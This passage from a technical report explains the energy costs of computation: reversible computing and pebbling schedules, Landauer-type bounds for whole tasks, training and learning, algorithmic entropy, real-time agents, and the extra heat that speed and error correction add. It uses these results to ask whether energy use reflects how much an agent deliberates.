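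### What it costs in time and memory

Running a computation forwards and then backwards takes about twice as many steps as running it forwards only. In Bennett's construction, a computation of T steps with an answer L symbols long takes 4T + 4L + 5 steps. T is multiplied by 4 instead of 2 because he splits each original step into two, one that writes a symbol and one that moves along the tape.

In lecture slides, Bennett compares the procedure to laying a row of stepping stones to cross a river and then removing them. The record needs one entry for every step, so a processor that takes a billion steps a second and records one bit per step would fill a gigabyte in eight seconds. Bennett thought the procedure's main drawback was the amount of memory it needed, while Quanta Magazine attributes its impracticality to the doubled running time.

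Bennett's 1973 paper already described a way to use less memory. The machine divides a long job into segments. After each segment, it stores its current state so that it can restart from there, then uncomputes the segment's record so that the next segment can reuse the memory. At the end, the machine copies the final answer and runs all the segments backwards, which clears the stored states.

Suppose a job takes a million steps and uses 100 symbols of working memory. If the machine splits the job into 100 segments of 10,000 steps, it needs 10,000 symbols for the record of one segment and another 10,000 for the 100 stored states, or 20,000 in all, compared with a million for the simple method. In general, the smallest total is 2√(Ts) symbols for T steps and a working memory of s symbols. But the machine performs every step twice forwards and twice backwards, so it takes twice as long as the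 simple method.

### Bennett's checkpoints

In 1989 Bennett took this idea further by clearing checkpoints along the way. A checkpoint is a complete copy of the machine's state at the end of a segment. Computer scientists describe the method as a game with pebbles on a line, where a pebble on position 3 means that checkpoint 3 is in memory. The player can add or remove a pebble only if there is a pebble on the position before it, because the machine needs checkpoint 2 both to compute checkpoint 3 and to uncompute it. The input counts as position 0 and is always available.

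Each move stands for one run of a segment, forwards to create a checkpoint or backwards to clear one. To cross two segments and keep only checkpoint 2, the machine creates checkpoint 1, creates checkpoint 2 and then clears checkpoint 1, which takes three runs. Crossing four segments takes nine.

| Run | Segment | Direction | Checkpoints in memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Forwards | 1 |
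| 2 | 2 | Forwards | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1 | Backwards | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | Forwards | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 4 | Forwards | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 3 | Backwards | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 1 | Forwards | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8 | 2 | Backwards | 1, 4 |
| 9 | 1 | Backwards | 4 |

In run 7 the machine computes checkpoint 1 again, having cleared it in run 3, because it needs checkpoint 1 to clear checkpoint 2.

To cross eight segments, the machine does these nine runs to reach checkpoint 4. It then does the same from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 8, which takes another nine runs. Finally, it clears checkpoint 4 by doing the original nine runs in reverse. That makes 27 runs, 14 forwards and 13 backwards, and the machine never stores more than four checkpoints at once besides the input. If it kept every checkpoint until the end, it would need only 15 runs but would have to store eight checkpoints.

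Every doubling of the number of segments triples the number of runs and adds one checkpoint. So 2ʰ segments take 3ʰ runs and h + 1 checkpoints, and the number of runs grows as the number of segments to the power 1.585. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) gives the formula for a more general version that joins k segments at each level instead of two. With h levels, kʰ segments take (2k − 1)ʰ runs and h(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. The table applies this formula to a job of 1,048,576 segments.

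| Levels (h) | Joined at each level (k) | Runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 2.1 million | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 4.2 million | 2,047 |
| 4 | 32 | 15.8 million | 125 |
| 20 | 2 | 3.5 billion | 21 |

With two levels, the machine runs each segment about four times, as in Bennett's 1973 proposal. With four levels, it needs only 125 checkpoints but runs each segment about 15 times on average. Cutting the checkpoints to 21 makes it more than 200 times slower than with four levels.

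*Parallel Spooky Pebbling Makes Regev Factoring More Practical* (2025) gives the general bound. For any ε above zero, a machine can cross n segments in time that grows as n^(1+ε), using a number of checkpoints that grows only as the logarithm of n. However, the number of checkpoints also includes a factor of ε2^(1/ε), which is about 100 when ε is 0.1 and more than 50,000 when ε is 0.05.

Bennett's scheme stores as few checkpoints as the rules allow. With S checkpoints, no schedule can cross more than 2^(S−1) segments and finish with only the last checkpoint in memory, so four checkpoints are enough for eight segments but not for nine. A faster schedule exists, though, because Bennett's scheme has room for four checkpoints while it builds checkpoint 4 but uses only three. A machine that used the spare room could build checkpoints 1 to 4 in order and then clear 3, 2 and 1. This takes seven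 runs instead of nine and reduces the total for eight segments to 25. Emanuel Knill proved an exact formula in 1995 that gives 25 as the minimum for four checkpoints and 21 for five.

For longer computations the difference is much larger. *The Exact Growth Rate of Space-Optimal Reversible Pebbling on Chains* (Yokoyama, 2026) proves that, with the fewest possible checkpoints, the number of runs in the fastest schedule grows as the number of segments to the power 1.332 instead of 1.585. With these exponents, a million segments would take roughly 100 million runs instead of 3.5 billion, although the lower exponent is exact only in the limit of very long computations.

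Programmers of quantum computers already face this scheduling problem, because quantum operations must be reversible until someone measures the result. *Parallel Spooky Pebbling Makes Regev Factoring More Practical* addresses it for a quantum method of factoring large numbers, and *Qurts* (2024) presents a programming language that uncomputes intermediate results automatically. The steps of a real program rarely form a simple line, since one result may depend on several earlier ones. *Qurts* notes that finding the best trade-off between time and memory in such cases is PSPACE-complete, which means no one knows an efficient method that works for every program.

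### Reversing a computation with no extra memory

In 1996 Li and Vitányi conjectured that every reversible simulation of an ordinary computation must follow the rules of the pebble game. If so, a reversible machine would always need some extra memory for checkpoints. *Reversible space equals deterministic space* (Lange, McKenzie and Tapp, 1997) refuted the conjecture with a method that needs essentially no more memory than the original computation.

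Their method keeps no record of past states. Each state of an ordinary computer leads to exactly one next state, but several states may lead to the same one. All the states that eventually lead to a particular final state therefore form a tree, with the final state at the root and the input on a branch. An ordinary computation goes straight from the input to the root. Wherever branches meet, it loses the information about which one it came from, so it cannot be run backward.

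The reversible machine instead walks around the outside of the tree, like someone going through a maze with one hand on the wall. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) explains that this walk, called an Euler tour, has only one possible next step and one possible previous step at every point. The machine can therefore follow it in either direction while storing little more than its current position. When it reaches the root, it copies the answer and walks back to the input.

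The drawback is that the machine may have to explore branches unrelated to its input. Bennett noted in 1973 that the states on these side branches typically outnumber those on the intended path by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Even a computer with 40 bits of memory has about a trillion possible states, and a program that normally takes a thousand steps could in the worst case pass through most of them.

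*Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* (Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi, 2001) describes methods that need less memory than Bennett's and less time than the tour of Lange and colleagues. Bennett's method can require the square of the original memory, because a computation with S bits of memory can run for up to 2^S steps and may therefore need about S checkpoints of S bits each. The tour needs hardly any extra memory but can take exponential time.

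Nobody has found a general method that runs as fast as Bennett's 1973 construction and uses as little memory as the tour. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* proves that no such method exists for machines with access to a certain kind of black box, but the question remains open for ordinary computers.

### More steps and a lower minimum

These methods all lower the minimum energy of a computation by adding steps. Bennett estimated that a typical computer discards about one bit per operation. A computation of a billion operations would then release at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹² joules of heat at 300 kelvin. The reversible version takes about two billion steps, and its Landauer bound is zero as long as the input and the answer stay in memory.

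The same thing happens by degrees in a machine with too little memory to avoid all erasure. Thumann and Soloveichik studied very long computations on a machine that can hold only a few checkpoints. The machine computes reversibly for as many segments as it can, erases its old starting point, and starts again from the checkpoint it has reached. The table shows the schedules that erase as little as possible.

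| Checkpoints the machine can hold | Runs per segment | Checkpoints erased per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 3.125 | 1/8 |

A machine with room for five checkpoints takes about three times as many steps as one with room for two, but the minimum energy it needs is an eighth as much. These figures apply when the checkpoints hold random data and the machine does not use the rest of its memory to clear them with less energy.

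A machine can also take extra steps to shrink what it has to erase. Vitányi compares this to compacting garbage before throwing it away. Suppose a machine's memory contains the first million binary digits of π, with no record of how they were computed. The digits look random, and an all-purpose erasure would release at least a million times kT ln 2 of heat. But if the machine finds a short program that produces the digits, it can use that program to clear them reversibly, leaving only the program to erase. The number of steps in the search may grow exponentially with the length of the data. Vitányi's survey includes a proof that for some data there is a long series of increasing time limits, where the machine needs to erase fewer bits under each limit than under the one before.

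So the minimum energy of two computations does not, alone, show which took more steps. The number of steps is not a reliable measure of deliberation either. In the example with three plans, the reversible program makes each comparison once and undoes it once, but considers only three plans. An agent that used the tour of Lange and colleagues could take a trillion steps to choose among the same three plans.

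On real hardware, the extra steps also use energy, because the machine has to run at a useful speed and cope with friction and errors. Thumann and Soloveichik therefore assign an amount of energy to each run of a segment and to each erasure. In the example with eight segments, the machine needs nine runs to clear checkpoint 4 without erasing it, so erasing it would use less energy if an erasure takes as much energy as five runs. If an erasure takes less energy than a single run, the best schedule erases every checkpoint as soon as the machine no longer needs it.

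Some companies are now developing chips that would benefit from reversible programs, but ordinary chips would not. If an agent on an ordinary chip switched to Bennett's 1973 method, its measured energy use would roughly double while it considered the same plans. The minimum energy for its computation, however, would fall almost to zero.

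## The minimum energy cost of a whole computation

Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy for erasing one random bit. To find the minimum for a complete task, such as choosing a chess move, physicists compare the information that goes in with the information that comes out, so they do not have to follow every bit the computer handles.

### From one bit to a complete task

*The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) derives the minimum energy a computation requires for a device that works in cycles, following an accounting convention of Wolpert's. Each cycle starts with every part of the device's memory in a known state. The device loads a problem, computes the answer, and clears everything except the answer. It then passes the answer to another device, which leaves the first device ready for the next problem.

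Loading the problem into memory in a known state has no minimum energy requirement, and neither does handing the answer on. That leaves the steps in between. Let H_in be the entropy of the problem in bits. Just after loading, the memory could hold any of the possible problems, so its entropy is k ln 2 × H_in. Just before the device passes on the answer, only the answer is uncertain, so the entropy is k ln 2 × H_out. The heat released is at least the temperature times the fall in entropy, which gives

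E_min = kT ln 2 × (H_in − H_out)

For an AND gate with two random inputs, the formula gives the same 1.19 kT ln 2 as before. If a program uses no randomness, H_in − H_out is the average amount of information about the problem that is missing from the answer.

Wolpert notes that this part of a computation's energy use depends only on which output goes with each input and how likely each input is. The formula doesn't include the number of steps or the running time, so two programs that always give the same answers have the same minimum, even if one takes a second and the other a year.

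The derivation assumes that the device ends with the same average energy it started with and that each stored value has the same internal entropy, unlike in Sagawa and Ueda's memories, where the entropies can differ. It also treats the computation as a single jump from input to output, which D'Ambrosia and colleagues call "all-at-once". They point out that this ignores what the device does with intermediate results. A device that erases these results will release more heat, but it can instead clear them by uncomputing, which reverses the steps that produced them.

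### A search through a billion plans

Suppose an agent reads a problem of 1,000 random bits, examines 2³⁰ (about a billion) candidate plans, and returns the 30-bit index of the best one. It then discards the problem.

The entropy of the input is 1,000 bits and the entropy of the output is at most 30, so the minimum energy is between 970 and 1,000 times kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin this is 2.8 to 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The lower figure applies if every plan is equally likely to be the best, and the higher one if the same plan is always the best. If the agent found the same answers after examining only a thousand plans, the minimum would not change. If it kept the problem in memory, the minimum would be zero, because it would have lost no information.

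Suppose a different machine writes 100 bits of intermediate results for each candidate plan and erases them, as if they were random, before moving to the next. It erases about 100 billion bits and releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules of heat, a hundred million times as much as it takes to discard the problem. If it examined ten times as many plans, it would release ten times as much heat, so energy would be a fair measure of this machine's deliberation.

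However, that heat comes from the machine's design and isn't required by the task. The 1,000-bit problem determines all 100 billion bits of intermediate results, so together they have an entropy of at most 1,000 bits, however random each one looks. The machine could have avoided almost all of the heat by using the problem to clear those bits.

The machine might instead draw 100 truly random bits for each candidate, for example to decide which part of the plan to vary. Erasing each bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. But producing a random bit can yield the same amount of work, as when the particle in the box pushes the piston out. The minimum net energy needed to produce and then erase the bits is therefore zero.

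Even the wasteful machine's 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules is very little. A 300-watt chip uses that much in about a trillionth of a second.

### Training a model and using it

D'Ambrosia and colleagues applied the input-output formula to fitting a straight line through the origin to a set of points, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning. Each point has an x value drawn from a bell curve and a y value equal to wx plus random noise. The device reads n points, calculates the best-fitting slope, keeps the slope and discards the points.

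They assumed that the device stores each number in single-precision floating point, a 32-bit format that works like scientific notation. When numbers are drawn from a bell curve, some exponents are much more common than others, so by their approximation each number has an entropy of about 26.5 bits rather than the full 32. A pair of x and y values has slightly less than twice that entropy, because x helps to predict y. If the slope and the noise contribute equally to the variation in y, each pair has an entropy of about 52.4 bits.

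The minimum energy for training is therefore

E_min = kT ln 2 × (n × H_point − H_slope)

where H_point is the entropy of one data point and H_slope is that of the fitted slope. The slope is a single number with at most 32 bits of entropy, and its entropy shrinks as more data make it more predictable. So for large n the minimum is nearly proportional to the number of data points. With 1,000 points, it is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. About 90% of this comes from the digits that the format stores for each number, and cleaner data lower the total a little.

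They also studied stochastic gradient descent, which reads a small batch of points, adjusts the slope, discards the batch and repeats. Each step starts with the slope from the previous step, so the entropies of the intermediate slopes cancel out when the steps are added up, leaving the entropy of all the data minus that of the final slope. The minimum grows in proportion to the number of steps, but only because each step reads new data. By the same formula, a device that stored 1,000 points and went over them a hundred times before erasing them would have the same minimum as one that went over them once.

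To use the trained model, the device multiplies a new x by the fixed slope ŵ and outputs the result. As long as ŵ isn't zero, dividing the output by ŵ recovers x. The output therefore has about the same entropy as the input, and the minimum energy is close to zero.

D'Ambrosia and colleagues note that rounding can raise the minimum energy above zero. If a device stores only two significant digits and the slope is 2, the inputs 5.1 and 5.2 both give an output of 10, so the device loses information. They also expect a minimum above zero for models with many parameters, because the inputs often can't be recovered from the outputs even with perfect arithmetic. The near-zero minimum for multiplying by a constant therefore doesn't apply to a language model answering a question.

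D'Ambrosia and colleagues also imagined a company that pays for the minimum energy of training and earns more from the model as its error falls. The expected squared error is 12.5% above the level set by the noise with 10 data points, 1% above with 100, and 0.1% above with 1,000. Each extra point reduces the error less than the last but adds about the same amount of energy, so there is a best dataset size, which shrinks as the price of energy rises. This is like the penalty U = u − λE, but with the minimum energy in place of the measured energy, so the price limits how much data the company uses but not how long the computer works on it.

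### The minimum for a single run

The input-output formula gives an average over many problems, and it depends on how likely each problem is. It does not give a minimum for one particular run. In the late 1980s Wojciech Zurek proposed a bound for this case. If a computer turns the input x into the output y, he argued, the heat it releases satisfies

Q ≥ kT ln 2 × K(x|y) + a constant

K(x|y) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x when given y. If x is a million coin flips and y is blank, K(x|y) is about a million, because any program that produces x is unlikely to be much shorter than a list of the flips. If x is the first million binary digits of π, K(x|y) is small, because a short program can produce them.

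Zurek imagined the computation in two stages. The computer first turns x into y plus a string s that contains just enough information to recover x from y. This step is logically reversible, so it has no minimum energy requirement. The computer then erases s, which releases kT ln 2 for each bit.

Kolchinsky (2023), in *Generalized Zurek's bound*, objects that Landauer's principle limits only the average heat over many erasures. For any one string s, an engineer could build a device that already contains a copy of s and uses it to clear the memory without releasing heat. Kolchinsky therefore derived a more general bound, which holds for classical and quantum devices and for computations with random results:

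Q / (kT ln 2) + log₂(1/p) + K(device) + a constant ≥ K(x|y)

Here, p is the probability that the device turns x into y, and K(device) is the length of the shortest program that describes the device's behavior. The device must therefore make up a total of K(x|y) from heat, noise and its own complexity. The table shows four ways to turn a random-looking string of n bits into n zeros. All figures are in bits, with heat in units of kT ln 2.

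| Procedure | Heat | Noise | Complexity of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly erase whatever is in memory | n | 0 | 0 |
| Let the memory become random, which happens to give all zeros once in 2ⁿ tries | 0 | n | 0 |
| Swap this particular string for zeros, using a copy built into the device | 0 | 0 | n |
| Use the built-in copy to absorb heat while the memory slowly becomes random | −n | n | n |

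Each row adds up to n. The swap is like moving the particle when the operator already knows which side of the box it is on, which takes no net work.

Neither bound depends on how long the computation takes. K(x|y) is the length of a program, and a short program can run for a trillion years. In the example with a billion plans, K(x|y) is never much more than 1,000 bits, because a program could write out the problem in full.

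Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general. A compression program can give an upper limit on K(x|y), but Zurek's and Kolchinsky's bounds require a lower limit. Kolchinsky notes that researchers often use compression to estimate Kolmogorov complexity anyway. His derivation assumes that some program could calculate the device's behaviour to any desired precision. He points out that whether every physical process satisfies this seemingly mild assumption is still an open question.

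### General-purpose machines

A universal Turing machine can run any program. In *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019) asked how much heat two idealized designs of such a machine would release for each program x.

They designed one machine to be thermodynamically reversible when coin flips determine the bits of its program. For a program x that is ℓ(x) bits long and has the output y, the machine releases

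Q = kT ln 2 × (ℓ(x) − K(y)) + a constant

K(y) is the length of the shortest program that produces y, so the heat depends on how much longer the program is than K(y). If a 10,000-bit program prints something a 1,000-bit program could have printed, the machine releases about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at 300 kelvin, apart from the constant. If the program is already the shortest one, only the constant remains. The machine can therefore produce any output, however long or complicated, with a limited amount of heat, but the user has to supply the shortest program, and no general method can find it.

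The other design releases kT ln 2 × K(x|y) of heat, the same as Zurek's bound. Kolchinsky and Wolpert proved that no design with computable heat can improve on this by more than a constant. Nobody could build this machine exactly, because K(x|y) is not computable, but engineers could in principle approximate it ever more closely. The constant can be large. A machine built specially for any one program could release far less heat, but it would have to be complex enough to make up the difference.

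In both designs, every run releases a finite amount of heat, and the minimum heat for producing any desired output is limited. But if someone picks programs at random, with the probabilities for which the design produces the least entropy, the average heat is infinite.

In both cases, the heat is independent of how many steps the program takes. This is partly because Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat the whole computation as one process that takes a fixed amount of time. They also leave out the random forward and backward movement of a real molecular machine, which other researchers have found produces entropy as the machine runs.

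### Entropy without probabilities

Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use Kolmogorov complexity to define entropy. They divide a physical system's possible states into small cells. The entropy of a state in cell x is the cell's Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), plus the logarithm of the cell's size. This sum is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the exact state.

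The new definition addresses Norton's complaint that the probabilities of a stored bit describe only somebody's uncertainty, because it doesn't use those probabilities. Ebtekar and Hutter give the example of a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The usual formula for entropy gives the average amount of work the robot can do, about half a charge's worth, but the robot can actually do either a full charge's worth or none. Their definition gives the right figure in each case.

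They prove a version of the second law in which this entropy can fall, but the chance that it falls by more than b bits is, apart from a small constant, less than 1 in 2ᵇ. They also derive a version of Landauer's principle for individual changes of state. If a system goes from x to y and x can't be worked out from y, either entropy flows into the surroundings or the change was improbable. Their inequalities include a bound of Kolchinsky's as a special case.

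The main assumption is that, apart from chance, the next cell depends only on the present one. Ebtekar and Hutter say it is still an open problem to determine when real systems come close to this. The definition also depends on which computer runs the programs. They estimate that even if translating between two computers took a 12-gigabyte program, the resulting entropies would differ by at most 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. That is negligible for a cup of coffee, but at 300 kelvin it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, as much as the wasteful machine released in its entire search. They expect the real difference to be far smaller.

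Ebtekar and Hutter conclude that a system produces entropy only when it moves randomly from cell to cell. A long search need not produce any entropy if each step determines the next and can be recovered from it.

### What an agent learns

Other results tie energy more closely to what happens inside an agent. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, describe two of them. Work by Still and colleagues on the thermodynamics of prediction relates dissipation to storing non-predictive information, which is information about the past that doesn't help to predict the future. Sebastian Goldt and Udo Seifert derived limits on learning, which Takahashi and Hayashi restate as

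Q ≥ kT ln 2 × I − TΔS

Here I is the number of bits that the learner gains about its data, beyond what it already knew, and ΔS is the change in the learner's entropy. If the learner's entropy has no net change, it has to release at least kT ln 2 of heat for every bit it learns. At 300 kelvin, this allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. The same limit applies to what the learner finds out about the world behind the data, because it learns about the world only through the data.

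This version of the bound assumes that the surroundings stay at one temperature, that the learner and the data never change at the same moment, and that what happens next depends only on their present state. It also assumes the standard relation between the heat released in a random change and the odds of the change happening in reverse.

The term TΔS matters because of blank memory, which is memory in a known state. Takahashi and Hayashi consider a learner that receives n blank bits and copies n bits of data into them. Copying is logically reversible, so the learner can gain all n bits of information while releasing almost no heat. But its entropy rises, and it uses up its blank memory. To learn more, it needs more blank memory or has to erase the old bits, which releases heat. Takahashi and Hayashi conclude that blank memory is a physical resource and that the accounting boundary has to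 include the energy used to prepare it, since otherwise a system could seem to learn an unlimited amount per joule.

The bound on learning does not limit deliberation. Once a chess program has stored the position on the board, it can examine a million continuations without learning anything more about the position in this sense, because its conclusions all follow from what it stored. I is therefore zero for the whole search, and if the program's entropy stays the same, the minimum heat is also zero. The bound applies when the opponent moves and the program takes in something new.

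### Agents that must respond in real time

An agent in the world usually has to act before it knows what will happen next. Thompson, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies*, calculated how much energy this requires. In their model, an agent receives one question at a time and must answer it before the next one arrives. A strategy specifies the probability of each answer, given the question and everything that came before. The minimum work per answer is

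w = kT ln 2 × (h + I − H)

The agent writes its answers on an initially random tape, and h is the entropy of the tape at each step. I is the information the agent's memory holds about the most recent question and answer. H is the entropy of the answer given the question but not the history.

In their example, Bob keeps asking Alice one of two questions at random, "Are you hungry?" or "Do you like sheep?" Alice must repeat her last answer if he repeats the question, and answer yes or no at random if he switches. She therefore has to remember the last question and her answer, which takes two bits. Here h is 1, I is 2 and H is 1, so each answer takes at least 2 kT ln 2 of work.

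If Alice could hear a very long list of questions before answering any of them, the minimum would fall to 0.5 kT ln 2 per answer. The other 1.5 kT ln 2 is the price of responding in real time. Thompson and colleagues show that, for the most efficient classical agent, this extra amount is always

w_extra = kT ln 2 × (I_past − I_next)

where I_past is the information that the memory holds about the exchange just past and I_next is what it holds about the next one. Alice stores two bits about the past, but they contain only half a bit about the next exchange, since Bob switches questions half the time. The rest is non-predictive information, and she has to store it because she doesn't know what Bob will ask.

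A quantum agent can store Alice's four possible memories in a single quantum bit, using overlapping states that can't be told apart perfectly. This lowers the minimum work per answer from 2 kT ln 2 to kT ln 2, and the extra work for responding in real time from 1.5 kT ln 2 to 0.5 kT ln 2. In another of the paper's examples, an agent acts at fixed intervals but receives inputs more and more often. The minimum heat per second then grows without limit for classical agents but stays bounded for quantum ones.

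Thompson and colleagues assume that the agent can't predict the questions, that its strategy stays the same over time, and that its memory holds only information from the past. The agent also has to leave the questions unchanged, so that it can't use them as fuel. In their analysis of quantum agents, the energy comes from a supply of partly blank memory, which is replaced after each answer and slowly reset later so that the agent itself can respond quickly.

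Of all these results, their result comes closest to describing an agent at work. The minimum energy grows with time because the agent uses energy for every answer. But a step in the model is one question and one answer, and any amount of computation can happen in between. If two chess programs always make the same moves, but one looks them up in an enormous table while the other searches a million positions each time, they follow the same strategy and so have the same minimum energy.

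## What speed and reliability add to the minimum

The two chess programs have the same minimum energy because the minimum applies to an ideal machine, which makes no mistakes and has unlimited time for each physical step. A real machine has to finish in time and work reliably despite noise, and meeting each requirement releases extra heat. If that extra heat grew with the number of steps, energy would be a better guide to deliberation than it appears from the ideal minimum.

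### Erasing a bit in a hurry

Suppose someone drags a bead through water. The drag force is proportional to the bead's speed, so moving it a distance d in time τ takes work proportional to d²/τ. Halving the time doubles the work. The same friction applies when the bead's position stores a bit, so erasing the bit in time τ takes an average of about

W = kT ln 2 + a/τ

The constant a depends on the device and on how well the experimenter chooses the procedure. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated limits on the extra work for the best possible procedure:

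V/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT − ln 2 ≤ 2V/(Dτ)

V is the average squared distance of the bead from the middle, and D measures how quickly the bead diffuses through the liquid. The limits apply to motion along a line with strong friction, in a memory with two matching wells that starts in thermal equilibrium. They also assume the experimenter can give the energy landscape any shape at any moment.

For a bead that rests 1 micrometre to the left or right of the middle, V is 1 square micrometre. D is about 2 square micrometres per second for a bead 200 nanometres across in water.

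| Time allowed | Extra work | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0.0025 to 0.01 kT | 0.70 kT |
| 1 second | 0.25 to 1 kT | 0.94 to 1.69 kT |
| 0.01 seconds | 25 to 100 kT | 26 to 101 kT |

The best erasure is near the top of its range when slow and near the bottom when fast. When time is short, it is best to push the bead only just past the middle and let it settle into the well afterwards. The bead then moves half as far during the erasure, which takes a quarter of the work.

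Proesmans and colleagues compared their optimum with three experiments, including the one by Jun and colleagues, and found that the extra work was three to six times the minimum for the same duration.

One reason is that experimenters can usually adjust only a few features of the wells. In *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied an experimenter who can only tilt the landscape and change its width. These controls push on the bead even if it is already on the correct side. For very fast and almost perfectly reliable erasure, the minimum work is twice as high as with full control. It also rises with the required success rate. In their simplest example, where the bead's starting position follows a bell curve, raising the success rate from 90% to 99.9% increases the work by almost half.

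The 1/τ law is also not universal. In *Work as a function of protocol duration* (2026), Barros, Whitelam and colleagues erased a memory with much less friction than the bead in water, a tiny springboard in air that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. The extra work followed the law for slow erasures. By their fit, an erasure lasting 20 vibrations, or 18 milliseconds, takes about 0.9 kT. The bead would need at least 14 kT to erase in the same time.

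When the erasure lasted less than about two vibrations, the springboard had no time to pass its heat to the air, and the work grew more slowly than the law predicts. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulation to find good procedures for this case. For an erasure lasting one vibration, the network's procedure took a quarter of the work of a simple procedure, though they don't claim it is the best possible.

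### A computation with a deadline

Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing*, applied the same law to whole computations. Suppose a computer has to perform N operations in a total time t, and each operation erases one bit. If it performs them one after another, each operation gets a time of t/N, and the total energy is

E = N kT ln 2 + aN²/t

If it has N processors that each perform one operation, every operation can take the whole time, and the total is

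E = N kT ln 2 + aN/t

Konopik and colleagues estimated *a* to be about 10⁻²⁰ joule-seconds, based on an Intel Xeon Phi processor. The table uses this figure for an agent that has one second to choose its next move.

| Operations | One after another | All at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 J | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ J |
| 10 billion | 1 J | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ J |

With a fixed deadline, the energy depends on both the number of operations and how the machine arranges them. Ten times as many operations take a hundred times the energy if they run one after another, but only ten times if they run in parallel. Most real tasks fall in between, because some operations need the results of earlier ones. If a tenth of the billion operations have to run in sequence, the best schedule takes about 0.0001 joules.

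These figures illustrate how energy grows but aren't predictions of what a real computer would use. Konopik and colleagues calculated the coefficient a by multiplying the processor's energy per operation by the time per operation, which assumes that all of that energy follows the 1/τ law. They also left out the energy for moving data to and from memory.

The constant a varies enormously between devices. The paper compared the processor's value with that of a memory made from molecular magnets at about 1 kelvin, and with Planck's constant, which might be the lowest value that quantum mechanics allows. It reported that no proposed device was known to reach that lowest value.

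| Device | a in joule-seconds | Extra heat for an operation lasting one nanosecond |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon Phi processor | 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ J |
| Molecular magnets | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ J |
| Possible quantum limit | 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 6.6 × 10⁻²⁵ J |

### Reversible steps also take time

Friction affects reversible logic in the same way. Suppose a gate switches when a charge q flows through a wire with resistance R. If the switch takes a time τ, the current is q/τ and the heat is

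current² × R × τ = q²R/τ

A gate that switches half as fast releases half as much heat above the minimum each time. If the gate is also logically reversible, that minimum is zero instead of kT ln 2, so a slow machine can release almost no heat per step.

With a deadline, though, the extra steps of a reversible program become expensive. Bennett's 1973 method takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary program, so each step gets half the time and releases twice as much friction heat. The total friction heat is four times as high. If an ordinary program erases one bit per step and both machines have the same a, the reversible program needs less energy only when

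t/N > 3a/(kT ln 2)

Here t/N is the time available for each step of the ordinary program. It is about 11 seconds with the processor's value of a at room temperature, and about 4 microseconds with the molecular magnets at 1 kelvin. Avoiding erasure therefore saves energy only if a machine has low friction or plenty of time.

### Noise has to go somewhere

A reversible machine also needs energy to correct errors. Suppose it stores three copies of each bit, and noise occasionally flips one of them. The machine compares the copies, records in blank memory which one differs, and flips that copy back.

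The data are now correct, but the note about the error is still in memory. The machine can't clear it by uncomputing, because the error came from outside and nothing else in the machine records where it happened. It has to erase the note or use more blank memory at the next check. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, the note has an entropy of about 0.24 bits, so erasing it after each check releases at least 0.24 kT ln 2 of heat on average.

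Gidney (2017), in *Reversible Computation isn't Free*, describes error correction as pumping noise back out of the computer, which amounts to clearing bits. He concludes that Landauer's principle applies to reversible computers, but that the minimum heat is proportional to the noise that leaks in, not the number of operations. His blog post doesn't give a proof, but the conclusion follows from the general form of the bound, heat ≥ −TΔS, because noise raises the memory's entropy and restoring the memory lowers it again.

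Suppose noise flips one randomly chosen bit in a million-bit memory every microsecond. Identifying the flipped bit takes about 20 bits of information, so correcting these errors releases at least 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules of heat per second at 300 kelvin. This minimum energy doubles if a search runs twice as long, but the machine would need the same amount to keep its memory intact while idle for that time. The minimum would depend on the number of steps only if the steps themselves caused the errors, for example because each gate fails once in a million uses.

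Gidney mentions two other ways in which a reversible computer uses energy. Loading a new problem overwrites the old contents of memory, and reading out an answer means amplifying it, which overwrites bits in the surroundings. For a long computation, he considers both negligible compared with what an irreversible computer would need. The supporting equipment may use much more. Quantum computers, for example, need refrigerators and ordinary computers to control them. Whether this energy counts depends on which equipment is included in the measurement.

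Living cells also use energy to avoid errors. When they build proteins, they misread the genetic code only about once in 10,000 times, far less often than any reversible single-step process could. According to *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, by Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, John Hopfield showed that cells can reach this accuracy by using energy to drive irreversible checking steps.

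### Three parts of the heat

Friction and noise are examples of a more general problem, which is that real computers run far from thermal equilibrium. Stochastic thermodynamics is the branch of physics that deals with heat, work and entropy in small systems that may change arbitrarily fast. For a machine whose surroundings have a single temperature, it divides the heat Q into three parts:

Q/T = fall in the machine's entropy + mismatch cost + residual

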